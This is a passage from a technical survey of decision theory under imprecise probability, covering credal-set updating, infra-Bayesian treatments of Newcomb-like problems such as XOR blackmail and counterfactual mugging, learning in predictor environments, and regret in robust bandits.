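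The refusal is consistent with the original plan. Before the draw, the worst case for both "99 cents unless the ball is yellow" and "a dollar if the ball is red" is an urn with no black balls, where the first is worth 33 cents on average and the second slightly more. But the player is acting on the worst case that the evidence counts against most, since the host's answer was three times as likely if the urn had no yellow balls as if it had no black ones.

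### Averaging hypotheses or taking their union

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. If it can give hypotheses Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and so on probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, it takes their *classical mixture*, the set of all sums

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, with each aᵢ taken from Ψᵢ.

If the agent can assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it finds the lowest value each hypothesis gives a payoff and averages these values, weighted by the probabilities, as in the example of the meteor. If it has no basis for probabilities, it takes the union of the hypotheses' sets, which Aryal and colleagues call a *Knightian mixture*, and a payoff gets the lowest value that any hypothesis gives it. Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.5, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 45 cents if the agent weights the hypotheses equally,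 and 30 cents if it takes their union.

When an agent averages several hypotheses, evidence changes their weights almost as it does in Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies each weight by that hypothesis's divisor, V(1) − V(0), then rescales the weights to sum to one. If nothing the agent does matters any more under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a divisor of zero and drops out.

These divisors depend on payoffs as well. Suppose the player gives equal weight to the hypothesis that the urn's composition is unknown and the hypothesis that it holds 30 balls of each colour. In both versions the host then says "not yellow". In the strict version, the divisors are 1/3 for the unknown composition and 2/3 for the known one, so the weight of the unknown composition falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In the generous version, the divisors are 1 and 2/3, so its weight rises from 1/2 to 3/5.

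The main objection to the update is that it depends on the prize for a yellow ball, which is no evidence about the urn's contents. A defender can answer that the original credal set, which does not depend on any prize, still describes the urn, and that the updated a-measures are meant only to summarise how much each remaining outcome matters to the original plan. This answer is reasonable for an agent whose only task is to act. It is less satisfactory for an agent that must also report its beliefs, or that may acquire new aims after the evidence arrives, because that agent would also have to keep the original set and the full record of evidence.

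### Rectangular sets

Another remedy keeps member-by-member updating and restricts the sets an agent may start with. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, consider an agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms after every possible piece of news. They prove that the agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its credal set is rectangular and it updates every member by Bayes' rule. Rectangularity is the condition that makes the robust Bellman equation exact. Here it means that combining one member's probabilities for the news with other members' conditional probabilities after each piece of news always gives a distribution that is also in the set.

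The urn's credal set isn't rectangular for the news "yellow or not". The chance of yellow and the chance of black given "not yellow" both range from 0 to 2/3, but each value of the first occurs with only one value of the second. Epstein and Schneider describe how to construct the smallest rectangular set that contains a given set by allowing every combination of such values. For the urn, this adds a distribution in which yellow is impossible and black is impossible given "not yellow", so the ball is certainly red, although the player knows that only a third of the balls are red.

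With the enlarged set, the lower expectation of "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to zero, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The player now plans to bet on red in the generous version and does so. The player has become consistent, but has lost a guarantee of 2/3 that followed from the known contents of the urn, and with it one of Ellsberg's two choices. Similarly, in the example of the coin and the card, the smallest rectangular set for the news "match or no match" includes every probability of heads from 0 to 1 before the friend speaks. The friend's answer therefore can't widen the interval, but the gambler no longer treats a fair coin as fair.

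A set can be rectangular for one kind of news and not for another. If the host announces whether the ball is red, the original set needs no enlargement, because the chance of red is always 1/3 and the share of black among the other balls can be anything. The method therefore requires little or no enlargement when an agent knows what it will learn and in what order, and its doubts about each step are unrelated to its doubts about the others. Epstein and Schneider argue that consistency is intuitive in many such situations but acknowledge that it may be limiting in some.

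### Keeping to the plan, or giving it up

The most direct way to be consistent is to choose a policy at the start and follow it. Evidence then determines only which branch of the policy applies, and the agent never revises its credal set. By definition, no other method has a greater lower expectation at the start. But the agent must consider every contingency in advance. If it receives ten yes-or-no answers, one after another, and picks one of two actions after each, there are 2,046 possible histories of answers and therefore 2 to the power of 2,046 deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits. The agent must also be able to keep to the policy when another action looks better under its updated beliefs.

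Edward McClennen and Mark Machina argued that an agent can do this by letting its earlier choices influence its later ones. Hanany and Klibanoff turn the idea into update rules. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some members of its set. It selects these members so that its chosen plan remains the best of the available plans with the same payoffs on the other branches. In the generous version of the urn game, the player can keep the members with at least 30 black balls. Black is then at least as likely as red under every remaining member. In the strict version, the player can keep those with at most 30.

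An urn with exactly 30 black balls belongs to both groups, but keeping only that distribution doesn't always let the player ignore the prize for yellow. Suppose the host also offers 60 cents if the ball isn't yellow. The best plan at the start is still black in the generous version and red in the strict one. After the news, to prefer black to the 60 cents, the player must keep only distributions that give black a chance of at least 0.6, and to prefer red, only those that give black a chance of at most 0.4. No distribution satisfies both conditions. Hanany and Klibanoff use a similar example to show that the updated set may have to depend on the options on offer and on the plan the agent chose from them. Their rules have an advantage over the infra-Bayesian update because they produce an ordinary set of conditional probabilities. Both approaches have the drawback that two agents with the same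 initial beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they were offered different prizes.

An agent can also accept that it will be inconsistent and plan for this. In the generous version of the urn game, a player who expects to switch to red values the game at 1/3 of a dollar. It would value the game at 2/3 of a dollar if it could commit to a bet on black beforehand, so it would pay up to 1/3 of a dollar to commit. This approach keeps beliefs separate from prizes, but the agent may pay to avoid evidence. Epstein and Schneider add that the theory is then incomplete unless it specifies how the conflict between the earlier and later selves is resolved.

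Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a rule that works backwards from the end of the decision and considers only payoffs that are still possible. An agent that follows this rule never changes its preferences, but it may care about when uncertainty is resolved, even if the final prizes and how they depend on the ball stay the same.

### Does repeated updating settle?

An agent that updates its credal set many times may hope that the set eventually stops changing. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, 2025) treat an update rule as a function F that turns one credal set into another, and look for a *fixed point*, a set that F leaves unchanged. They define the distance between two credal sets as the greatest distance from any member of either set to the other set. If each set is an interval of chances of heads, this is the larger of the gap between the lower ends and the gap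 between the upper ends.

Their first theorem is that F has at least one fixed point if it is continuous and the space of outcomes is compact. Continuity means that small changes in the old set cause only small changes in the new one. Compactness is a technical condition that holds, for example, when there are finitely many outcomes. Without continuity there may be no fixed point. Suppose a rule raises both ends of an interval by 0.1 if the upper end is below 0.9, and otherwise lowers them by 0.1. Starting from [0.3, 0.7], the interval moves to [0.4, 0.8] and then [0.5, 0.9], and alternates between those two from then on. Rules that use hard thresholds or select a single best model can also be discontinuous, so the theorem may not cover maximum likelihood updating.

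Even if a fixed point exists, repeated updating may not lead to it. A further theorem guarantees that it will if F is a *contraction*, which in the simplest case means that F shrinks the distance between any two sets by at least some fixed proportion. F then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updating approaches it from any starting set. For example, a rule that moves both ends of an interval halfway towards 0.5 is a contraction. It turns the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 into 0.4 to 0.6, then 0.45 to 0.55, and in the limit leaves only 0.5, the fair coin.

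Member-by-member Bayesian updating is continuous under fairly mild conditions, so the first theorem applies to it. Caprio and colleagues also claim that it converges at a geometric rate to a unique fixed point if the priors and the probabilities they use for the evidence are bounded away from zero and infinity. This can't be true in general, because if the evidence is equally likely under every value of the unknown quantity, Bayes' rule leaves every prior unchanged, and every credal set is then a fixed point.

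Their simulation illustrates a more favourable case. An agent has three bell-shaped priors for an unknown average whose true value is 0. The priors are centred on 2, 3 and −2, with variances of 1, 2 and 2, and each observation equals the average plus noise with a variance of 1. As the agent updates, the centres and variances change less and less. After ten observations that happen to average zero, for example, the centres are about 0.18, 0.14 and −0.10. The agent's model of the noise is correct in this simulation. Caprio and colleagues leave a general proof of convergence to the true value for later work.

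The theorems also assume that every step applies the same function, as if the same evidence kept arriving. For evidence that varies, Caprio and colleagues enclose the limit between two other credal sets, but only under further conditions, and someone must first show that the limit exists. A stable set can also be uninformative. The gambler's interval from 0.3 to 0.7, which ten heads in a row left unchanged, is stable from the start.

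## What should an agent do when its choice has been predicted?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. Omega, the predictor from the betting game, has already put $1 million in box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it causes. The agent can't change what is already in box B, and box A adds $1,000 in either case, so this theory recommends taking both. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by its expected utility given that the agent performs it. Taking only box B is evidence that the box is full, so this theory recommends doing so if Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

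### Why ordinary credal sets cannot express the problem

The theory of credal sets normally describes an option by its payoff in each state of the world, and applies the same distributions over states to every option. This is reasonable for bets on an urn, whose contents don't depend on the bet. But in Newcomb's problem, using the same distributions for both options already decides the answer. If the states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty", taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each state, so it has the higher expected value under every distribution.

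*Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell, 2023) uses an example from Joyce to show how this reasoning can go wrong. A man offers to protect a parked car for $10. People who refuse find their windscreens smashed, and a new windscreen costs $400.

| Act | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
|---|---|---|
| pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| refuse | −$400 | 0 |

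Refusing saves $10 whether or not the windscreen is smashed, but it makes a smashed windscreen more likely. If the chance of a smashed windscreen is 10% after paying and 90% after refusing, paying costs $50 on average and refusing costs $360.

Blackwell's answer covers a family of *suppositional* decision theories. They tell the agent to suppose that it performs an act, revise its probabilities, and compute the act's expected utility with the revised probabilities. The evidential theory revises by Bayes' rule, and causal theories revise as if somebody had intervened to make the agent perform the act. An agent with a credal set prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every member of the set. The driver therefore pays if, under every member, refusing raises the chance of damage by more than 2.5 percentage points ($10 divided by $400). The driver can be very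 unsure of both chances and still know that they differ by more than this.

Blackwell represents such preferences with a *set of desirable gambles*, the gambles that the agent strictly prefers to no gamble. One way to evaluate an act is to keep the agent's beliefs fixed and find a gamble whose expected value under those beliefs equals the value of the act. Blackwell proves that this works only if the rule for revising beliefs to suppose the act is a form of *general imaging*, which moves the probability of each possible world to worlds where the agent performs the act, in proportions that don't depend on the agent's probabilities. The main causal theories fit this description. Bayes' rule in general does not, because it rescales all the probabilities by their total.

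A different method works for every suppositional theory. It assigns each act a gamble that pays the act's usual amount if the agent performs the act and nothing otherwise. The agent evaluates these gambles with an invented distribution that makes all acts equally likely and gives the states their revised probabilities for each act. For the parked car, the gamble for paying minus the gamble for refusing is worth ½ × (−50) − ½ × (−360) = 155 dollars, so paying is better. Blackwell warns against reading the equal probabilities as the agent's expectations about its own choice.

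The agent must also revise each member of its set as a whole. Suppose one member puts the chance of damage at zero after paying and 50% after refusing, and another puts it at 60% and 90%. Paying is then worth −$10 under the first member and −$250 under the second, while refusing is worth −$200 and −$360. Paying is better under both members, but the ranges of values for the two acts overlap. An agent that first sums up its opinions about each act separately generally needs a gap between the ranges to prefer either act, much as in interval dominance.

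Someone still has to supply the rule of supposition. Blackwell lets the agent be unsure about the rule too. Such an agent prefers one act to another only if every candidate rule ranks it higher. In Newcomb's problem, an agent unsure whether to use the causal or the evidential rule would have no preference.

### Deleting the contradictions

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a description of the predictor instead. For each policy that Omega might predict, the description gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe. The literature on this construction measures outcomes by losses between 0 and 1, so the agent picks the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest. There are four steps:

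1. Add the predicted policy to the state of the environment, as something the agent doesn't know.
2. Allow every possible prediction, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. As long as the agent's actions match the prediction, use the probabilities of observations that go with that prediction.
4. If an action contradicts the prediction, delete the probability of that branch and don't move it anywhere else.

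If the problem repeats, the prediction becomes unknown again at the start of each round.

Omega is never wrong in this description, so a branch with a wrong prediction is a logical contradiction and is deleted. A deleted branch adds nothing to the expected loss, so an agent that judges each choice by its largest expected loss ignores it. In Newcomb's problem, let winning $1 million be a loss of 0 and winning $1,000 a loss of 1. With wrong predictions deleted, the largest loss is 0 if the agent takes only box B and 1 if it takes both boxes, so it takes only box B. The same calculation holds over any number of rounds. An agent that has this description among its hypotheses must therefore learn to take only box B if it is to have low regret when the description is true.

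After a deletion the probabilities no longer sum to one, so the theory replaces distributions with a more general object called a *contribution*, which assigns each outcome a weight of at least zero, with the weights summing to at most one. A *supracontribution* is a closed convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights. Lowering weights never increases the loss, so including these contributions doesn't affect any choice. A supracontribution works like a credal set with degrees of membership. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest number p, up to 1, for which p times the distribution is in the set.

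Contributions are a special kind of a-measure. If the payoff is one minus the loss, a contribution with total weight m becomes an a-measure with λ = m and b = 1 − m. The deleted probability therefore counts as if it led to the best possible payoff.

### Infinite reward for refuting Omega

An earlier version of the construction kept all the probabilities and changed the payoffs. An agent that did something Omega had not predicted went to "Nirvana", a state with infinite reward. Suppose box A holds $1 and box B holds $100 or nothing. If the prediction is right, taking only box B is worth 100 and taking both boxes is worth 1. If it is wrong, either choice is worth infinity. A maximin agent picks the choice with the higher worst-case value, so it takes only box B.

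One online critic called this an artificial intervention, arguing that a theorist who wants to ignore some cases could cross them out instead of giving them infinite value so that the rule ignores them. Kosoy replied that the trick was no longer necessary because the theory could now let the probabilities be zero in those cases, which is close to what the critic had asked for.

Missing probability also suits learning better than an infinite reward does. With an infinite reward, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a contradiction is enough to rule out a prediction, while a chance of zero has no effect. No finite amount of data can show a learner that a probability is exactly zero rather than tiny. Kosoy considers rules with this jump incompatible with learning. If the agent deletes probability instead, a tiny chance of contradiction changes the expected loss only slightly.

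A drawback of this change is that the zero point of the loss scale now matters. In ordinary decision theory, adding the same constant to every loss leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Here, the constant adds less to a branch with missing probability, so it can change the ranking. Kosoy calls this property odd and suspects it may be an unavoidable consequence of learning.

### A letter about termites

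In Newcomb's problem, the construction and evidential decision theory agree. They disagree in a problem called XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. The letter the blackmailer has prepared claims that exactly one of two things is true:

- there are no termites, and the agent will pay the blackmailer $1,000;
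- there are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter only if this claim is true. An agent that pays on receiving the letter therefore gets it whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time. An agent that refuses to pay gets it only when the house has termites.

Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so the evidential theory recommends paying. But paying doesn't remove any termites. An agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The causal theory correctly recommends refusing.

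For each policy, the construction also includes the case where the blackmailer predicts wrongly. If the agent's policy is to pay but the blackmailer has predicted a refusal, then with probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, and the agent loses nothing. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that branch disappears. If the agent's policy is to refuse but the blackmailer has predicted payment, the 0.99 branch disappears because the refusal contradicts the prediction, and the termites still cause an expected loss of 0.01. Across correct and wrong predictions, the largest expected loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

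### Paying for a prize that did not come

Both standard theories go wrong in *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses under both the causal and the evidential theory. Yet a policy of paying earns an average of $4,950 a round, compared with nothing for a policy of refusing.

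On a linear scale where winning $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1, getting nothing is a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.99. The table compares the construction's results in all three problems.

| Policy | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss that remains if it is wrong | Probability deleted if it is wrong | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
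| Newcomb: take both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blackmail: pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01099 |
| Blackmail: refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mugging: pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mugging: refuse | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

In every row, the largest loss occurs when the prediction is correct, so the agent ranks its policies by how they actually perform. It pays the mugger because it compares whole policies before the toss, and the infra-Bayesian update ensures that it still follows the chosen policy after seeing heads.

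### Transparent boxes

The construction fails if the agent can see into box B before it chooses. Suppose Omega puts $1 million in box B only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B after seeing the money there. A policy then has two parts, one for an empty box and one for a full box. Let $1 million be a loss of 0, $1,000 a loss of 0.999, and nothing a loss of 1.

| If box B is empty | If box B is full | Loss if the prediction is right | Largest loss in the construction |
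|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | 0 | 1 |
| take one | take both | 1 | 1 |
| take both | take one | 0 | 0.999 |
| take both | take both | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An agent that would take one box on seeing the million always gets it. But suppose Omega wrongly predicts that this agent would take both. Box B is then empty, so no action the agent takes can contradict the prediction, and the construction deletes nothing. The worst case for every policy is therefore an empty box, where the agent can get at most $1,000, from box A. This makes the agent indifferent between the last two policies in the table, although one would really win $1 million and the other $1,000.

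Transparency alone doesn't prevent the construction from finding the best policy. In another version, Omega leaves box B empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega then has to fill B, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. If Omega wrongly predicted that the agent would take both boxes and left B empty, the agent would contradict the prediction by taking only B, so the construction finds this policy.

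### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates these cases is called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. The exact condition compares at least one best policy with every other policy. If the two would act the same way in every situation that can arise when Omega correctly predicts the other policy, then the other policy must be equally good.

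If Omega fills box B only for agents who would leave the $1,000, "always take one box" fails the test when compared with "take one box if B is empty, both if B is full". An agent with that second policy always finds B empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. "Always take one box" would make the same choice if B were empty, but it is a far better policy. The problem's other best policy fails in the same way when compared with "always take both".

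A theorem states what pseudocausality guarantees. Let the agent face the problem in endless rounds with losses L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, and let its total loss be

(1 − γ)(L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …),

where γ is a discount factor below 1. If the problem is pseudocausal, the smallest worst-case loss in the construction approaches the true smallest loss as γ approaches 1. Any policies that become optimal in the construction in this limit also become optimal in the real problem. The main steps of the proof are these:

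1. A correct prediction is always possible, so a policy's largest loss in the construction is never below its real loss.
2. Suppose the agent follows the best policy that passes the test, and call its real loss L\*. By pseudocausality, any prediction that would make it lose more than L\* in some round carries a positive chance of contradiction. With finitely many predictions, at most some fixed share s < 1 of the probability survives such a round.
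3. If the worst case uses such predictions in m rounds, at most sᵐ of the probability survives, and the total loss can't be more than that.
4. A small m leaves more probability, but a few bad rounds hardly matter when γ is close to 1. The total loss therefore approaches L\*.

The theorem concerns long repetition, and its guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that faces a problem once.

### How a small error rate helps

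Suppose that when Omega predicts the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, it still puts the money in the box by mistake with probability ε. This gives an agent that would take only one box a chance to refute the wrong prediction, which makes the problem pseudocausal.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the losses are rescaled so that $1,001,000 is 0, $1 million is about 0.001 and $1,000 is about 0.999. If Omega predicts "always both", an agent whose policy is "both if empty, one if full" finds an empty box 99% of the time and has a loss of about 0.999. The other 1% of the time, it finds a full box and takes only that box. This contradicts the prediction, so the branch disappears, and after n such rounds only 0.99ⁿ of the probability is left. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts the prediction, so none of its probability disappears.

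| Number of rounds | Largest average loss of "both if empty, one if full" | Largest average loss of "always both" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

In a single round the agent is still indifferent, but with two or more rounds it prefers the policy that wins the million. The worst-case loss gradually approaches that policy's real loss of 0.001. In the Nirvana version, a single round would be enough to create this preference, because even a 1% chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

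Convergence is slow if Omega is very accurate, so a nearly perfect predictor is almost as hard to deal with as a perfect one. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is Omega's error rate. With an error rate of one in a million, the agent needs about 100 million rounds to reduce the largest loss to 0.004.

Kosoy doesn't think an agent should be expected to succeed against a perfect predictor of this kind. If the agent sees a full box, it should discard any hypothesis that ruled this out and act on the others. An agent that kept to a plan made for a supposedly impossible observation could not learn from its mistakes. Every decision theory also does badly in some contrived problem, such as one that pays everybody except the theory's followers. Some standard of fairness is therefore necessary, and Kosoy proposes that pseudocausality be part of it. The critic of the Nirvana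 trick replied that a learning agent should still be able to solve such problems. Kosoy's point about learning is strong, but the infra-Bayesian agent can still do worse than others. In the version with transparent boxes, it may miss a million dollars that an agent able to commit itself to taking one box would get.

### Death in Damascus

So far the agent has chosen between fixed actions, but randomising helps in *Death in Damascus*, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be in whichever city it has predicted he will choose. Causal decision theory's recommendation is unstable. If he is inclined to flee, Death will probably be in Aleppo, so he should stay. But if he is then inclined to stay, Death will probably be in Damascus, so he should flee.

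Suppose he flees with probability p, and Death knows p but not the result of his coin toss. If Death picks its own city by a separate draw with the same odds, he survives when the two draws differ:

chance of survival = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The man's chance of survival is zero if he always flees or always stays, and 0.18 if p is 0.9. It is highest, at 1/2, when he tosses a fair coin. Death can't reduce this by always going to the likelier city, because the fair coin makes both cities equally likely. But if Death foresees the toss itself, as Omega could in one version of the betting game, the man has no chance of survival, whatever the value of p.

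The infra-Bayesian construction can represent the toss as an observation that the man makes before he acts. If dying is a loss of 1, always staying and always fleeing each have a worst-case loss of 1. Suppose instead that he flees on heads and stays on tails. If Death predicts this correctly, Death knows only the odds of each action, and the loss is 1/2. If Death predicts that the man will always flee, the man dies when the coin lands heads. When it lands tails, he stays, which contradicts the prediction, so that branch disappears and adds no loss. The loss is again 1/2, so the coin is the better choice under this construction. If Death can foresee the toss, a correct prediction gives a loss of 1, and the coin is no better than a fixed choice.

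### What simple learners converge to

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied whether an agent can find the best policy by trial and error, without any theory of predictors. Their agents are *value-based*, meaning they estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Rewards can depend on the agent's current policy as well as its action.

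They proved that such an agent can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem this can exclude the best policy. Suppose Omega knows the agent's odds but doesn't foresee its draw, and fills box B with probability q when the agent takes one box with probability q. The average rewards are then

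- $1,000,000 × q for taking one box;
- $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 for taking both.

Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one, whatever q is. The only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which earns the agent $1,000 a round. If Omega instead foresees each actual choice, taking one box averages $1 million and taking both averages $1,000, so the same learner takes one box. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether Omega predicts its probabilities of choosing each option or the choice it actually makes.

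In Death in Damascus, if Death knows only the odds, the fair coin is the only ratifiable policy, because any other odds make one city safer. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments a value-based learner normally can't converge to it and so never settles on any policy.

An agent can avoid this trap by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. It could treat each policy as a slot machine and use the bandit algorithm Exp3 to choose among them. Kosoy accepts that this would work in repeated Newcomb-like problems, but calls it blind trial and error that misses the point. The agent doesn't use regularities in its environment to narrow down the enormous number of policies.

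### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

A reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that the agent seems to follow evidential decision theory and give no probability to worlds where Omega is wrong. The introduction's author agreed that the infra-Bayesian and evidential agents match exactly on Newcomb's problem. But the evidential agent pays the blackmailer and refuses the mugger, while the infra-Bayesian agent does the opposite. They differ because the evidential agent conditions on what it has seen, and so drops the branches where its policy would have mattered.

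One of Kosoy's problems shows the difference without any threats. Omega tosses a coin and shows it to the agent, who presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent that considers itself equally likely to press any button after the other result values A at a third of $4, or $1.33, and presses C. A causal agent with the same belief also presses C, though both agents would do better to press A whatever the coin shows.

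Let $4 be a loss of 0, $3 a loss of 1/4 and nothing a loss of 1. If the agent always presses A, a correct prediction gives a loss of 0. The worst wrong prediction is that it would press A after heads and something else after tails. It then gets nothing after heads, and the tails branch disappears when it presses A there, so the loss is 1/2 and button C is safer in a single round. But each wrong prediction of this kind removes half of the remaining probability, so over n rounds the largest average loss from pressing A is only 1/(2n). With three rounds that is 1/6, which is less than the 1/4 loss from getting $3, so the agent presses A.

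A related complaint is that the construction only returns what the theorist puts in. This is partly fair, because the hypothesis itself states that Omega can't be wrong, and once wrong predictions are ruled out of Newcomb's problem, taking one box follows immediately. Kosoy replies that the important question is what an agent can learn. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how its world works, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis about Omega as one among many and discover that it is true. The same rule also gives the best policy in the blackmail and mugging problems, where at least one of the standard theories fails. It doesn't always give the theorist's preferred answer, as the transparent boxes show.

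### Functional decision theory

*Functional decision theory* recommends that an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. This gives the best policy in all the problems above, including the one with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. Advocates of infra-Bayesianism describe their theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that a learning agent can run the approximation as code.

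The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage over functional decision theory because it doesn't need *logical counterfactuals*, only a set of predictions and a way to recognise a contradiction. Functional decision theory requires working out what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output from its actual one, and nobody has a general method for doing this. Blackwell suspects that general imaging could represent the theory. For each possible world, the imaging rule would then give the probabilities of the worlds where the kind of agent who performs the act might end up. That would settle the form of the theory, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

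The claim of approximation is fair for pseudocausal problems that repeat many times, but it can fail for a single round, as button C shows. The examples also make the comparison easier than it might be elsewhere, because each one specifies exactly what happens when Omega correctly predicts each policy. They don't test cases where it is unclear what counts as a prediction of the agent, such as an opponent who reasons similarly but not identically to the agent.

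Since functional decision theory is itself poorly defined, Kosoy has suggested testing instead whether an agent would want to bind itself in advance to a policy that it wouldn't otherwise follow. A causal agent would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before Omega's prediction, and an evidential agent would bind itself to refuse the blackmailer. Kosoy states that an idealised infra-Bayesian agent has no need to do this in pseudocausal problems. For this idealised agent, any chance of a contradiction outweighs every loss, as with infinite reward, so it has the jump that she considers incompatible with learning. She expects a similar result for the ordinary theory in repeated problems but has not yet formulated it.

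## How fast can an agent learn which set of probabilities is true?

A hypothesis helps an agent only if the agent can discover that it is true. Most work on how quickly it can do so uses the *robust bandit*, also called the imprecise bandit. This is a repeated choice problem in which each hypothesis assigns each option a credal set over outcomes.

### One round at a time

Suppose hypothesis M is true. Each round has three steps:

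1. The agent picks an option a.
2. An adversary, who has seen this choice and all the earlier rounds, picks a distribution from M(a), the credal set that M assigns to the option.
3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and works out its reward, a number between 0 and 1.

The adversary can pick a different member of the set every round. It picks after seeing which option the agent chose, so the agent gains nothing by choosing between options at random. If the agent has a random device whose outcome the adversary can't foresee, each choice of odds for the device counts as a separate option with its own credal set.

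Let V(M) be the highest lower expectation of reward that any option has under M. This is what a maximin agent that knew M could guarantee each round. Over T rounds, the agent's regret against M is

max over all environments that M allows of { T × V(M) − expected total reward }.

The agent doesn't know M, so it needs a policy whose regret grows more slowly than T against every hypothesis in its class.

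### Two options and two hypotheses

Suppose the agent has two options and considers two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, option 1 averages at least 0.6 and option 2 at least 0.2. Under hypothesis B, option 2 averages at least 0.5 and option 1 is unconstrained. So V(A) is 0.6 and V(B) is 0.5.

Both hypotheses can be true at once. If option 1 always averages 0.7 and option 2 always averages 0.5, the environment satisfies both sets of constraints. Low regret against B requires an average reward of about 0.5, but low regret against A requires about 0.6, so the agent must average about 0.6. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis gets a reward close to or above the highest V(M) among the true hypotheses, so it also takes advantage of environments that are not hostile. If option 1 averages only 0.3, hypothesis A is false, so the benchmark is 0.5 and the agent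 has to move to option 2.

Over 10,000 rounds, it is enough for the agent to play option 1 until its total reward falls more than 215 short of 0.6 per round, then play option 2 for the remaining rounds. If A is true, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the chance of such a shortfall to one in 10,000, even if the adversary adapts. If B is true, the agent's total reward when it switches is at most about 216 short of 0.6 per round, and it averages at least 0.5 per round afterwards, so its regret is at most about 216, or 0.02 per round. The table shows roughly what happens if option 2 always averages 0.5.

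| Average reward of option 1 | True hypotheses | Benchmark per round | Round of the switch | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A and B | 0.6 | never | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | B | 0.5 | 715 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 for 5,000 rounds, then 0.3 | B | 0.5 | 5,715 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 | B | 0.5 | 4,300 | 0.52 |

In the last row the agent abandons the better option. This doesn't count as regret, because hypothesis B allows option 1 to become worthless at any moment.

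### Why not use the best action in hindsight?

With only two options, Exp3 would keep the agent's reward close to that of the better one in hindsight. But when each option is a policy for a whole episode of a robust decision process, regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Appel and Kosoy cite a 2020 theorem by Tian and colleagues for this result.

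A combination lock shows how this can happen. Suppose each episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the adversary gives a reward of 1 at the end only if the choices match a fixed secret sequence. The best policy in hindsight gets this reward in every episode. But there are about a million sequences, so the agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find the right one. If the credal sets allow any final reward from 0 to 1, every policy has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no regret even if it fails to find the sequence.

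The worst-case benchmark also depends on what counts as a round. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and treats each move as a separate round. Cooperating earns 0 points if the agent has just defected, whereas defecting always earns at least 1. The benchmark is therefore 1 point per move, and an agent that always defects meets it. If a round is instead a block of 100 moves, as in Arora and colleagues' method, the benchmark is at least 297 points per block, so an agent with low regret must do about as well as one that cooperates.

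### Hypotheses made of equations

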